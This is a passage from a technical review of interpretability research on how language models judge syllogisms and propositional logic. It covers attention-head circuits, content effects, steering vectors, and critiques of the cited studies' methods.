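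The head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished 160M model was hardly active at this stage, and gave the second mention less than 1% of its attention. When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the finished version of the corresponding head into each early model, the model gained 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring. This is good causal evidence that the three sizes have heads with the same role.

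A similar imbalance, with copying in place and suppression still weak, might also explain the reversed pattern in GPT-2 small, though a small model is not the same as a half-trained one. The results fit less well with the idea that one suppression mechanism serves every task, because the fully trained Pythia 1B gets nearly every name right but scores 0.30 on letter syllogisms.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* ablated attention heads by role in three model families. In Qwen3, this did much more damage than ablating random heads. Mistral deteriorated sharply in both cases, so without the comparison to random heads its result would have looked like a successful replication.

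Models that perform equally well can depend on different internal activity. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on questions about simple facts and rules until each was at least 93% accurate. They then set the activity at full stops and question marks to zero, or kept only that activity. The punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's. Some of this difference may come from the training, since they updated all of GPT-2's weights but used a lighter method for the other two. Setting activity to zero is also a harsh intervention. Still, the results suggest that a mechanism found in GPT-2 may not exist in other models that are just as accurate.

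### Larger models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full syllogism test on a larger model. The closest is *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (Chen, 2026), which covers Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 31B. Chen trained short sequences of vectors that, when placed before a syllogism, made the models reverse their correct verdicts. Chen did not look for the components behind correct answers and explicitly does not claim to have found a reasoning circuit.

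A replication with verdicts would need to distinguish a failure to recognise valid arguments from a general preference for one answer. In Qwen3.6, the trained prefixes mostly gave the model a general preference for "invalid". When the wording or the prompt was new, they changed 72% to 74% of correct "valid" verdicts to "invalid" but spoiled only 0.1% of the correct "invalid" ones, since the preference favoured the right answer for invalid arguments. Ablating a head could have the same effect, and the head would then look necessary for recognising valid syllogisms even though removing it had only biased the model towards one answer.

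## What happens when the premises concern familiar things

When a syllogism's terms are letters, its conclusion is neither plausible nor implausible on its own. When the terms are familiar, a model's answer may also depend on whether the conclusion is true in the actual world, which has no bearing on validity. Researchers call this influence the content effect, or belief bias, and psychologists documented it in people long before anyone looked for it in language models.

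A training example from SemEval-2026 Task 11, a competition in judging syllogisms, shows how the effect can arise. Simplified, it reads "Not all canines are fish. No fish are mammals. Therefore, all canines are mammals." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, so the correct answer is "invalid".

### Measuring the effect

To separate the content effect from ordinary mistakes, researchers vary validity and plausibility independently, which gives four kinds of argument. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built 1,280 syllogisms this way. They combined the 64 possible pairs of premises with ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, and gave half of the arguments true conclusions and half false ones. They tested ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3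 and Gemma 3 families. Qwen2.5-32B had these accuracies:

| Argument | Conclusion | Immediate verdict | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Plausible | 100.00% | 98.67% |
| Valid | Implausible | 60.92% | 93.10% |
| Invalid | Plausible | 67.50% | 86.64% |
| Invalid | Implausible | 98.04% | 100.00% |

Their formula for the content effect compares accuracy where plausibility supports the right verdict with accuracy where it opposes it:

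$$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{v^+,p^+} - A_{v^+,p^-}) + (A_{v^-,p^-} - A_{v^-,p^+})\big]$$

Here *A* is accuracy, *v* marks valid (+) and invalid (−) arguments, and *p* marks plausible (+) and implausible (−) conclusions. For immediate verdicts, this gives

$$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1.0000 - 0.6092) + (0.9804 - 0.6750)\big] = 0.348$$

A value of 0 means plausibility makes no difference, and 1 means it determines every verdict. With written reasoning, the same calculation gives about 0.095 (0.096 in one of the paper's tables and 0.095 in another). Across the ten models, the effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 for immediate verdicts and from −0.006 to 0.147 after written reasoning.

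The formula compares valid arguments only with other valid arguments, and invalid ones only with other invalid ones. A model that called every argument invalid would score 0, which is correct because content would not affect its answers. SemEval-2026 Task 11 instead averages the gap between plausible and implausible arguments with the gap between valid and invalid ones. The same model would score 50 out of 100 on that measure, so content effects from different studies are not directly comparable.

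### How current models behave

The best models of 2025 made almost no mistakes on ordinary syllogisms. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models, and accuracy ranged from 51.9% for Llama 3.2 1B to 99.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with six models above 95%. Belief bias, measured as accuracy on arguments where logic and believability agree minus accuracy where the two conflict, averaged 10.81 percentage points, but it was below 2 for each of the four most accurate models.

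A general preference for one verdict could explain much of the larger gaps. Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions with nonsense words as unbelievable, and their totals imply that 64 of the 82 agreeing arguments are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 conflicting ones. A model that always answered "incorrect" would therefore show a gap of 52 points. The last column below estimates the gap each model would show if content had no influence, based on its overall accuracy on valid and on invalid arguments.

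| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy on valid arguments | Measured gap | Gap expected without a content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 99.1% | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | 91.6% | +7.9 | +4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 46.7% | +31.6 | +23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | 16.2% | +46.9 | +43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | 93.1% | −13.7 | −25 |

Nearly all of Llama 3.2 3B's gap, the largest in the study, is what one would expect from a model that rejects most arguments. Gemma 3 27B's readiness to accept arguments would produce a more negative gap than the one observed, which suggests that the model has an ordinary content effect even though it seems to have the opposite bias. Half of the arguments used nonsense words, so the real effect of familiar content may be larger than these gaps.

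Competitors in SemEval-2026 Task 11 reduced the content effect mainly by separating an argument's form from its content. The system by Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score on the English validity task. It extracts an argument's mood and figure, partly with a language model, and checks whether they match one of the 24 valid forms. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, instead fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on arguments with placeholders in place of real-world terms, and reached 96.34%. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) also describes a system that abstracts an argument's structure before judging it.

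*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* separates the translation of an argument from the inference. A 4-billion-parameter model judged arguments with 84.17% accuracy and a content effect of 14.67 on the competition's scale. When the model only translated each argument into logical notation and a theorem prover decided whether it was valid, accuracy rose to 95.83% and the content effect fell to 2.28. But when the model judged the translated formulas itself, accuracy was only 79.22% and the content effect was 20.21. The formulas kept names such as "electronicdevice", so the translation had not removed the familiar content.

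Success with a prover or a lookup table is no evidence about how a language model makes inferences, because the inference takes place outside the model. The competition's smaller content effects also need care. Its measure ignores the direction of each difference, so chance differences do not cancel out. For a model with the same accuracy *a* on all four kinds of argument and *N* arguments of each kind, the UFAL-CUNI team derived the expected score:

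$$\mathbb{E}[CE] \approx 200\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{\pi N}}$$

An unbiased model with 98% accuracy should still score about 2.3 on a test with about 48 arguments of each kind, such as the English test. Based on the team's simulations, only four submissions to the English validity task had a content effect that chance could not easily explain.

### GPT-2 Medium's heads on real words

Kim and colleagues tested whether the heads they had found with letters also matter when the terms are words. They built two sets of 90 syllogisms in the form Barbara. One set has true premises, as in the argument that all men are mortal. The other has at least one false premise, for example:

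> All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are

The right completion is "blond", which follows from the premises even though it is not true of pilots in general. To build the sets, the researchers chained simple statements from a database of common knowledge, kept only words that are single tokens in GPT-2, sorted the arguments with GPT-4 and checked the results by hand.

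Removing the letter circuit's heads lowered the logit difference on both sets, so the circuit is necessary whether the premises are true or false. When the researchers ablated the other heads and restored the circuit, performance recovered substantially with true premises but stayed below the intact model's level with false ones. The circuit is therefore not sufficient for arguments with false premises.

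Kim and colleagues suggest that other heads encode beliefs that interfere with the circuit, but this doesn't fit the direction of the failure very well. If the ablated heads had mainly pulled the model from "blond" towards the more plausible "people", removing them should have raised the score above the intact model's. Instead, the score stayed too low, which suggests that on balance these heads were helping the model reach the right answer. They may process the words in some way that the circuit depends on, or support unusual combinations that are never needed when the terms are letters.

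The sets also differ in vocabulary. The true-premise set has 70 different middle terms and the false-premise set has only 35, so a few middle terms must recur in the false set. Mean ablation over prompts that often contain the same word can preserve information about that word. This could favour the middle term and so lower the score even if belief had no role. A cleaner test would rearrange the same words into true and false premises.

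Accuracy on the completion task shows that real words affect other models too, though not always in the direction that belief bias would predict:

| Model | True premises | False premises | Difference in points | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 40% | 51% | +11 | 99% |
| Pythia 1B | 31% | 43% | +12 | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 81% | 70% | −11 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 96% | 90% | −6 | 100% |
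| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 99% | 90% | −9 | 100% |

The Llama and Qwen models did worse with false premises, but both Pythia models did better. True premises are difficult partly because the model can't identify the right completion by whether it is true. "All men are humans" and "all men are mortal" are both true, so the choice may depend on how strongly "men" is associated with each word.

### Changing only the subject

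To test for such associations, Kim and colleagues replaced the subject term and left the middle and predicate terms alone. If "cars" replaces "men", the prompt becomes:

> All cars are humans. All humans are mortal. Therefore, all cars are

The first premise is now absurd, but "mortal" still follows. A mechanism that used only the form of the argument would favour "mortal" over "humans" as much as before.

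With real words, the swap reduced the logit difference by 0.66 on average, with a spread of 1.27. With letters, the average reduction was 0.00, with a spread of 0.64. The researchers describe the real-word result as a 299.96% change from the baseline. If the baseline is the original logit difference, the percentage is large because that difference was only about 0.22, which gives odds of roughly 5 to 4 for the right word. A reduction of 0.66, though small in absolute terms, would then lower it to about −0.44, or odds of roughly 3 to 2 for the wrong word.

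The spread is wide enough that, if the changes were roughly normally distributed, the swap would have *increased* the right word's lead on about 30% of the prompts.

The zero average for letters is weaker evidence than it looks. Kim and colleagues chose the letters at random and used every ordering of each set, so swapping one subject letter for another should leave the average about the same even in a model that is very sensitive to the subject. The spread is more informative. Individual letter prompts typically moved by about 0.64, roughly half as much as prompts with real words, so the identity of the subject affected both kinds of prompt, but more strongly when it was a real word.

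Kim and colleagues conclude that knowledge from training contaminates the letter circuit through additional attention heads. The swap supports the claim that familiar words influence the answer, but it does not show which components carry that influence. It might pass through the MLPs or the heads that the letter search found. To find out, an experimenter could patch each head's original output into the prompt with the new subject. A head that restored the lead with real words but had little effect on individual letter prompts would be a good candidate for one of the additional heads.

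### Directions for validity and plausibility

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the source of the content effect in directions of the residual stream instead of in heads. Their models performed the judging task, and also a separate task of classifying 1,056 statements as true or false. At the last token before the answer, the researchers averaged the vectors from the cases where the model was about to answer "valid", and subtracted the average from the cases where it was about to answer "invalid":

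$$v_{\text{validity}}^{l} = \mu_{\text{valid}}^{l} - \mu_{\text{invalid}}^{l}$$

They did this at every layer *l* and obtained a plausibility vector in the same way from the "true" and "false" answers. They sorted the cases by the model's own answer, right or wrong, so the validity vector represents the answer the model is about to give rather than actual validity.

An experimenter can use a vector of this kind as a steering vector, adding it to the residual stream to push the answer one way. The researchers added the validity vector when the model would have answered "invalid" and subtracted it when the model would have answered "valid". They then measured steering power, the proportion of verdicts that flipped. It was close to 0 in early layers and close to 1 in late ones. The plausibility vector had a similar effect on judgements of truth, in similar layers.

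To compare the vectors, the researchers used cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Two vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the average similarity between the validity and plausibility vectors was 0.53 to 0.64, counting only layers with a steering power above 0.75, though the main text gives the lower end as 0.48. The controls were vectors for whether a request is harmless and whether one term is more general than another. Their similarities to the validity vector were 0.10 to 0.13 for one and −0.12 to −0.17 for the other.

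This overlap would explain why models are more likely to judge an argument valid when its conclusion is plausible. If the vectors have equal length and a similarity of 0.6, adding the plausibility vector moves the model's activity 60% as far in the validity direction as adding the validity vector does. The researchers confirmed that adding plausibility vectors can flip a model's judgements of validity, and that adding validity vectors can flip its judgements of truth. Every model except Qwen3-4B had at least one layer where this worked more than 75% of the time. Qwen3-4B reached about 50%.

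The controls don't exclude a simpler explanation. "Valid" and "true" are both favourable verdicts, so the vectors may overlap because they share a general direction for approval. In the controls, the model judged which term is more general, which has no favourable answer, and whether a request is harmless, which is a rather different kind of approval. A better control would have the model judge whether sentences are grammatical or sums are correct. If vectors from those tasks flipped verdicts on validity as easily as the plausibility vector did, the overlap would have little to do with beliefs about the conclusion.

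Models whose vectors overlapped more also tended to have larger content effects. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect. Asking for an immediate verdict instead of written reasoning was associated with an increase of 0.188, equivalent to a change of about 0.34 in similarity. The overlap may help explain differences between models, but it hardly differed between the two ways of answering, so it doesn't explain why writing out the reasoning makes models less biased.

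Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that the overlap arises because valid arguments in the training data usually have true premises. The data would then contain few valid arguments with implausible conclusions, so a model could learn to treat validity and plausibility as nearly the same.

They also tried to remove the bias. They subtracted the average activity on the truth task from the average activity on the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it at one layer:

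| Model | Layer | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43 | 81.62% → 82.21% | 0.348 → 0.072 |
| Qwen3-14B | 26 | 86.54% → 96.70% | 0.213 → 0.043 |

The intervention greatly reduced Qwen2.5-32B's content effect, mostly by spreading its errors more evenly; its overall accuracy barely changed. The paper's accuracy figure averages the four kinds of argument equally, and the content effect is the difference in accuracy between the kinds where plausibility helps and those where it misleads. Accuracy on the misleading arguments must therefore have risen from about 64% to 79%, while accuracy on the others fell from about 99% to 86%. Qwen3-14B seems to have improved on both, though the paper gives the same 96.70% for that model's written reasoning, so one of the two figures may be an error.

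### Steering towards correct verdicts

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025), Valentino, Kim and colleagues built their steering vector from right and wrong answers. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms from 24 forms and first trained probes to find where the models' activity contained information about validity and plausibility. The probes did best about three quarters of the way through the layers, so the researchers steered there, at the last token of the prompt.

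They subtracted the average activity before wrong verdicts from the average before correct ones. With φ for the model's activity and Δφ for this difference, the intervention is

$$\tilde{\phi} = \phi + \alpha\,\Delta\phi$$

where α sets the strength and sign. The researchers tried values from −3 to 3 and reported the one with the highest ratio of accuracy to content effect. The content effects below use a scale of 0 to 100 and a measure like the competition's, so a general preference for one verdict raises them.

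| Model | Steering | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Fixed α | 58.17% → 73.56% | 44.04 → 6.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed α | 78.27% → 85.10% | 30.77 → 14.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Fixed α | 85.00% → 83.27% | 8.46 → 1.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed α | 88.85% → 89.90% | 5.39 → 0.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Conditional | 77.79% → 92.60% | 17.50 → 4.04 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Conditional | 85.29% → 85.28% | 7.12 → 5.19 |

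For Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B, the best α was negative, which moves the model away from its average activity before correct answers. That would be strange if the vector represented sound reasoning. Negative values generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and positive values on invalid ones, so the vector seems mostly to change how often the model judges an argument valid. If a model gives one verdict too often, this change can raise its accuracy considerably without making it any better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

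No fixed value of α helped Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 3B, so Valentino and colleagues chose its sign separately for each argument. Their method, K-CAST, stores the model's activity on labelled training arguments, finds the stored examples most similar to the new argument, and takes a majority vote among them on whether the new argument is valid. If the vote is "valid", α is negative, which favours that answer. Otherwise α is positive.

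K-CAST relies heavily on a separate classifier trained on correct labels. The classifier decides whether the argument is valid, and the steering vector pushes the model to give the same verdict. The rise from 77.79% to 92.60% for Llama 3.2 3B shows that the model's internal activity contains information about validity that its answers don't fully reflect. It does not show that the model would normally use that information. The test arguments also came from the same 24 forms as the labelled examples, which makes it easier for the classifier to find close matches.

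Steering also affected other tasks. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by about 2% on English for Llama 3.2 1B and by 8.6% for Gemma 2 9B. On ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 53.6% for the Llama model and from 53.6% to 56.4% for Qwen2.5 7B, but fell from 62.2% to 52.2% for Gemma. If the vectors had captured a general ability to follow logical form, the gains would probably have been more consistent.

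### Control over the verdict and the source of the inference

Changing the residual stream along a direction at the last token, late in the network, may flip the model's answer by overwriting a judgment of the argument that the model has already computed. The flip shows that later layers respond to that direction, but the inference itself could have taken place in earlier layers or at earlier positions, such as the words of the conclusion.

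Activation patching has the same limitation when it restores a late component. Weak steering effects in early layers don't show where the inference happens either, because the last token may not yet have received the relevant information at those layers, or later layers may erase what the experimenter added.

Steering also leaves necessity untested. Bertolazzi and colleagues added and subtracted their vectors at natural strength, which makes it less likely that the flips came from abnormally large activity. But adding something can change an answer even if the model does not ordinarily depend on it. To test necessity, an experimenter would have to remove the variation along the validity direction and leave the rest of the activity intact:

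$$r' = r - \big[(r - \mu)\cdot \hat{v}\big]\,\hat{v}$$

Here *r* is the residual stream at the last token, μ is its average over a balanced set of arguments, and v̂ is the validity vector scaled to length 1. After this operation, valid and invalid arguments have the same component along v̂. If the model then failed to tell them apart but could still answer unrelated questions, the direction would be necessary for its verdicts. If its accuracy hardly changed, other directions must also encode the verdict. Removing a random direction and the grammar or arithmetic direction would be suitable controls.

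### Connecting the directions to attention heads

Even if a direction proved necessary, it would still be unclear which components write to it. So far, the evidence about attention heads comes mostly from GPT-2 Medium completing syllogisms, while the evidence about directions comes mostly from larger models judging arguments. Qwen2.5 1.5B is a reasonable model for studying both together, since it completes letter syllogisms perfectly and its instruction-tuned version judges arguments with 75.67% accuracy before steering. The experiment would need to use the same version for both tasks.

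The prompts should change validity and plausibility separately while keeping most of the words in place:

| Conclusion | Valid premises | Invalid premises |
|---|---|---|
| Some labradors are animals (plausible) | Some labradors are dogs. All dogs are animals. | All labradors are dogs. Some dogs are animals. |
| Some labradors are plants (implausible) | Some labradors are dogs. All dogs are plants. | All labradors are dogs. Some dogs are plants. |

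Only the positions of "some" and "all" change within each row, so a difference in the model's activity can't come from one conclusion being more believable than another. Plausibility changes within each column, while the form stays the same.

Because the residual stream is a sum, the experimenter can calculate how much each head contributes to the validity direction at the last token. Some heads might contribute more when the argument is valid, whether or not the conclusion is plausible, and others when the conclusion is plausible, regardless of validity. The second group would be candidates for the source of the content effect. Patching each head's output between the prompts would show which contributions affect the verdict, and path patching could trace the earlier heads that influence those contributions.

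The next step would be to ablate the heads that respond to validity and check whether the gap between valid and invalid arguments along the direction shrinks. Suppose the gap falls from 4 units to 1 and the verdicts get worse. The experimenter could then keep the heads ablated but restore each argument's original value along the direction. If the right verdicts returned, the heads would affect the verdict largely through that direction; otherwise, they must also affect it in some other way.

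Running the same ablations on the completion task would show whether the two tasks share a mechanism. Any shared heads would be especially interesting if they still distinguished the valid prompts above from the invalid ones. The same terms occur the same number of times and in the same places in both, so a preference for the term mentioned once could not help tell them apart.

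## Experiments on propositional logic

Syllogisms relate terms, such as "men" and "mortal". In propositional logic, each letter stands for a whole statement, such as "it is raining", and the logical words "and", "or", "not" and "implies" join these statements. "All men are humans" contains none of these words, so propositional logic represents it with a single letter. Barbara then becomes "P. Q. Therefore, R", which is invalid because nothing connects the three letters. The two logics therefore cover different arguments, and a model could have components for one that are useless for the other.

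The meaning of most of the logical words fits in a short table:

| P | Q | P and Q | P or Q | P implies Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True | True |
| True | False | False | True | False |
| False | True | False | True | True |
| False | False | False | False | True |

If "P implies Q" and P are both true, only the top row is possible, so Q must be true. If "P implies Q" is true but P is false, either of the last two rows is possible, so Q could be true or false.

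Propositional problems make it easy to test whether a component responds to a logical word, because replacing "or" with "and" can change the right answer while the proposition letters stay in the same positions. The experiments on GPT-2 Medium's syllogism heads included no such comparison.

### One problem with two rules

In *A Implies B* (NeurIPS 2025), Hong, Dikkala and colleagues gave three language models problems that each consist of two rules, three facts and a question. In one example, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E". The facts, given in separate sentences, are that A and D are true and B is false, and the question asks for the truth value of C.

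A few worked examples before each problem showed the models how to answer with a minimal proof, which for this problem is "A is true. A or B implies C; C True." The researchers studied the model just before it writes the first letter of the proof, because that letter depends on several steps. The model has to find the rule about C, look up A and B among the facts, and choose the one that is true. B is wrong because it is false, and D because it belongs to the other rule.

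Google's Gemma-2-9B got about 83% of these problems right, and Mistral-7B about 70%. Mistral's accuracy was 96% on questions about the simple rule, "D implies E". Both kinds of question require the model to find a rule, so most of Mistral's errors on the "or" rule probably come from choosing between the two facts.

To search for the circuit, the researchers changed the C in the question to E, so that the proof should start with D instead of A. They then patched activity from one version of the problem into the other, a form of causal mediation analysis, and measured the logit of A minus the logit of D.

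### Four families of heads in Gemma-2-9B

The search found 13 heads, out of 672 in the model, and the researchers sorted them into four families:

| Family | Heads | Where they act | What they mainly attend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule locating | 19.11, 21.7, 22.5, 23.12 | The C in the question | The C in "A or B implies C" |
| Rule moving | 20.7, 23.6, 24.15 | The colon before the answer | The C in the question and the two tokens after it |
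| Fact processing | 24.5, 25.7, 26.0, 26.12 | The same colon | "A is true" |
| Decision | 28.12, 30.9 | The same colon | The letter A in the rules and facts |

MLPs mattered much less. Nearly all of them scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means that a patch fully switches the model to the other answer. The exception was the first MLP, which seems to do little more than prepare the tokens for later layers.

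Some of the evidence for the roles comes from patching a head's query, key and value vectors one at a time. The head's attention weights depend on the query at the current position and the key at each position it might read from. The values determine what the head copies from those positions. Patching the vectors separately can show whether a head matters because of where it attends or because of what it copies.

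**Rule locating.** Head 19.11 gives, on average, over 85% of its attention from the C in the question to the C at the end of the relevant rule. To check that this attention matters, Hong and colleagues swapped the order of the two rules, which moves the relevant rule without changing the answer. They then patched keys from the swapped version into the original. A's lead over D fell most when they patched the keys used by heads 19.11, 22.5 and 23.12, and by head 17.9, which isn't among the 13. Pairs of heads share a key in this model, so the experiment cannot always isolate one head.

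**Rule moving.** For head 23.6, patching the value has a large effect, but patching the query or key does not. The head therefore reads from the same place whichever rule the question is about, and only the content it reads changes. About half of its attention goes to the letter in the question, roughly five times as much as to any other token in the problem.

In the fact-processing family, head 26.12 gives about 60% of its attention to the sentence with the right fact. The researchers then reversed the truth values of A and B, which made B the right first letter. Patching the keys in the facts and patching the heads' outputs both supported the role of heads 25.7 and 26.12. Neither patch singled out 24.5 or 26.0, which are included in the family more because of where they attend.

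At the decision stage, head 30.9 gives about 80% of its attention to the correct letter when the model answers correctly. Patching the head's query changes the answer, which suggests that earlier heads determine where it attends.

### Keeping only the thirteen heads

To test whether the 13 heads are sufficient, Hong and colleagues ran the model on the question about C. From the letter in the question onwards, they fixed every other head to the output it has when the question is about E, so the 13 heads were the only heads whose output could depend on the actual question. They did not fix the outputs of the MLPs.

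The table gives A's lead over D as a fraction of the intact model's lead, and includes results for Mistral-7B's own circuit. A value of −1 means that D leads A by as much as A leads D in the intact model.

| Heads free to respond to the question | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| The whole circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| The circuit without its rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
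| The circuit without its rule-moving heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| The circuit without its fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| The circuit without its decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

Suppose the intact Gemma model gives A a lead of 4 logits. With only the 13 heads free, A leads by about 3.8 logits. When the decision heads are also held fixed, D leads by about 4.4 logits.

This is a strong result for so few heads. Thirteen heads chosen at random would probably leave the score close to −1, since nearly all the model's other heads carry activity from the wrong question.

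The table shows that the retained circuit needs all four families to overcome the rest of the model. Its lower rows don't show whether the intact model needs each family to solve the problem. The test fixes hundreds of other heads, so no backup head can take over for a missing family, as one might in the intact model. Besides not supplying the right information, the fixed heads carry information that favours D.

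Mistral provides some evidence of redundancy. Its heads share keys and values in groups of four, and patching one head sometimes had little effect because the others in its group outweighed it. The researchers discovered the importance of heads 9.25 and 9.26 only when they patched the whole group.

### What choosing A over D requires

The score in the sufficiency test compares A with D, and both are true. A model can prefer A to D simply because A belongs to the rule about C, without using the fact that A is true and B is false, or the meaning of "or". A circuit that raised A and B equally would still score well.

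This probably explains why the circuit without its fact-processing heads does better than the other reduced circuits. In Gemma, it keeps a slight preference for A. On the usual patching scale from 0 to 1, it scores

$$\frac{0.17 - (-1)}{1 - (-1)} = 0.585$$

so more than half of the effect survives. Hong and colleagues call what remains almost trivial after any family is gone, but that description fits this case poorly. A sufficiency test that compared A with B would be much more informative about the logical step. The prompts for it already exist, since the researchers reversed the truth values of A and B to study individual heads.

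A model could also solve these problems with a shortcut, by finding the rule that ends with the letter in the question and outputting a letter from that rule that is stated to be true. For "or", this is close to a correct procedure, so the shortcut differs less from inference than it did for letter syllogisms. But in the "implies" problems, the letter in the question always comes after "implies", so the reverse case isn't tested. Given "C implies A. A is true. What is the truth value of C?", the right answer is "undetermined", because "C implies A" doesn't mean that A implies C. A model whose heads only matched letters would tend to say that C is true.

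The paper also concludes that the models reason lazily, meaning that they do most of their reasoning after they reach the question. The main search could hardly have found anything else, because the two versions of the problem are identical up to the letter in the question, so patching before that point has no effect. If the model worked out at the end of the facts that C is true and stored the result, the search would find only the heads that later retrieve it. The experiments with reversed facts offer better support, since they show late heads reading directly from the facts, but they don't rule out some earlier preparation. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they define a reasoning circuit narrowly, as components that respond to the question, and leave the earlier processing of rules and facts unexplained.

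### Mistral, a larger Gemma and small trained models

Mistral-7B has the same four families of attention heads, but in different layers and with less regular boundaries. Head 14.26 helps locate rules and also processes facts, and head 15.8 moves information only when the question concerns the simple rule. The fact-processing heads tend to attend less to false facts. Reversing the truth values and patching the keys of one group of four heads, 16.12 to 16.15, moved the answer about a third of the way from one letter to the other. No other group had a similar effect, which is fairly good evidence that this group reads truth values.

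Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B use their rule-locating and decision heads again after the first part of the proof, when they write out the rule. This suggests that the heads retrieve relevant text more generally, not only the first letter of an answer.

The researchers gave Gemma-2-27B a harder set of problems, in which the first rule could contain "or" or "and". With A true and B false, changing "or" to "and" means the proof should start with B, because B being false is then enough to leave C undetermined. Patching between the two versions identified heads 23.13 and 23.31, which attend to the words "and" and "or" and strongly affect the decision heads. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that a head responds to logical form, since the letters and facts are the same in both versions.

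Hong and colleagues suggest that these operator heads may not exist in the 9B model, or may not matter much there. But they analysed that model only on "or" problems, so they would have missed a head that responds to "or", just as a search confined to Barbara syllogisms misses heads for "no". The apparent difference between the two Gemma models may come from the choice of problems.

They also found that some of the larger model's fact-processing heads affect the output directly, whereas in the 9B model most of the influence passes through the decision heads. Their analysis of the 27B model was shorter because they had limited computing power, and the paper reports no sufficiency test for that model's circuit. It also gives the model's accuracy as 86% in one place and nearly perfect in another.

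For comparison, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on problems with longer chains of rules. The smallest one that reached 100% accuracy had three layers with three attention heads each and no MLPs. When the question concerned the chain without "and" or "or", a simple classifier could read the answer from the residual stream after the second layer, at the position of the letter in the question, with over 97% accuracy. The third layer then copied it to the final position. When the question concerned the chain with "and" or "or", the first two layers produced a partial answer, such as a letter that was true, and the third layer narrowed it down to a letter in the relevant rule.

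A single direction in the second layer's output controlled which of these the third layer did. Subtracting it on problems about the simple chain made the model start a correct answer for the other chain. Adding it on problems about the other chain moved over 95% of the third layer's attention to the question, but the model failed to produce the right letter for the simple chain in more than 90% of cases. The direction thus switches the third layer's behaviour without supplying the information needed for both answers.

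The small model is less modular than Gemma or Mistral, because the same heads do different jobs depending on the question. It still makes no mistakes, so solving such problems doesn't require distinct families of heads. The comparison doesn't show whether the difference comes from training on ordinary text, because the models also differ greatly in size, and a network with only nine heads has little room for separate families.

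### Eleven rules in four models

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), by Chen, Yan and Pan, covers a wider range of problems. The researchers tested Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 20,000 pairs of prompts. A typical prompt is:

> A is True, B is False, (A and B) is

The model has to answer "True" or "False". Each prompt is paired with another, which usually has different truth values that reverse the answer. The prompts fall into 11 categories named after laws of logic, such as double negation ("not not A" is equivalent to A) and De Morgan's laws ("not A or not B" is equivalent to "not both A and B"). Some problems take one step and others take two, as in "C is A and B, D is True, C or D is". Each problem comes in two orders, with the facts before or after the expression.

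The model never has to use the laws. It can find the value of "not A or not B" by looking up the values of A and B, without using De Morgan's equivalence. The task is closer to calculating with truth values than to deriving a conclusion from general rules.

Some two-step problems can also be solved in one step. In the example, D is true, so "C or D" is true whatever C is. Similarly, if D were false, "C and D" would be false whatever C is. If the data set assigns truth values evenly, a model could answer about half of the two-step problems without working out the intermediate value. When the facts came first, Qwen3-8B was slightly more accurate on two-step problems (87.6%) than on one-step problems (86.4%).

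Accuracy also varied in ways that logic doesn't explain. When the facts came before the expression, Qwen3-14B solved every De Morgan problem but only 54.1% of the contradiction problems, which are built on "A and not A". Putting the expression first reduced its accuracy on "A or not A" problems from 86.1% to 51.4%. GPT-2 Medium was similarly sensitive to order on syllogisms.

The researchers disrupted one part of the prompt at a time, at each layer, by replacing the activations at its tokens with the average over the whole prompt. The most damage came from disrupting the facts in early layers, the expression in middle layers, and the final part of the prompt in middle to late layers. Consistent with this, patching single positions in the residual stream showed the important information moving from the truth values to the last token of the expression, and then to the last token of the prompt.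 This order appeared in all four models.

The start and end of this route are almost inevitable, because the truth values enter the model at the facts and the answer has to come out at the last token. The intermediate stop at the end of the expression is more informative. It cannot occur when the expression comes before the facts, because the model has not yet processed the truth values. In that order, the truth values remained important through the middle layers, and in Qwen3-14B some of their influence passed to where the prompt mentions the variables again.

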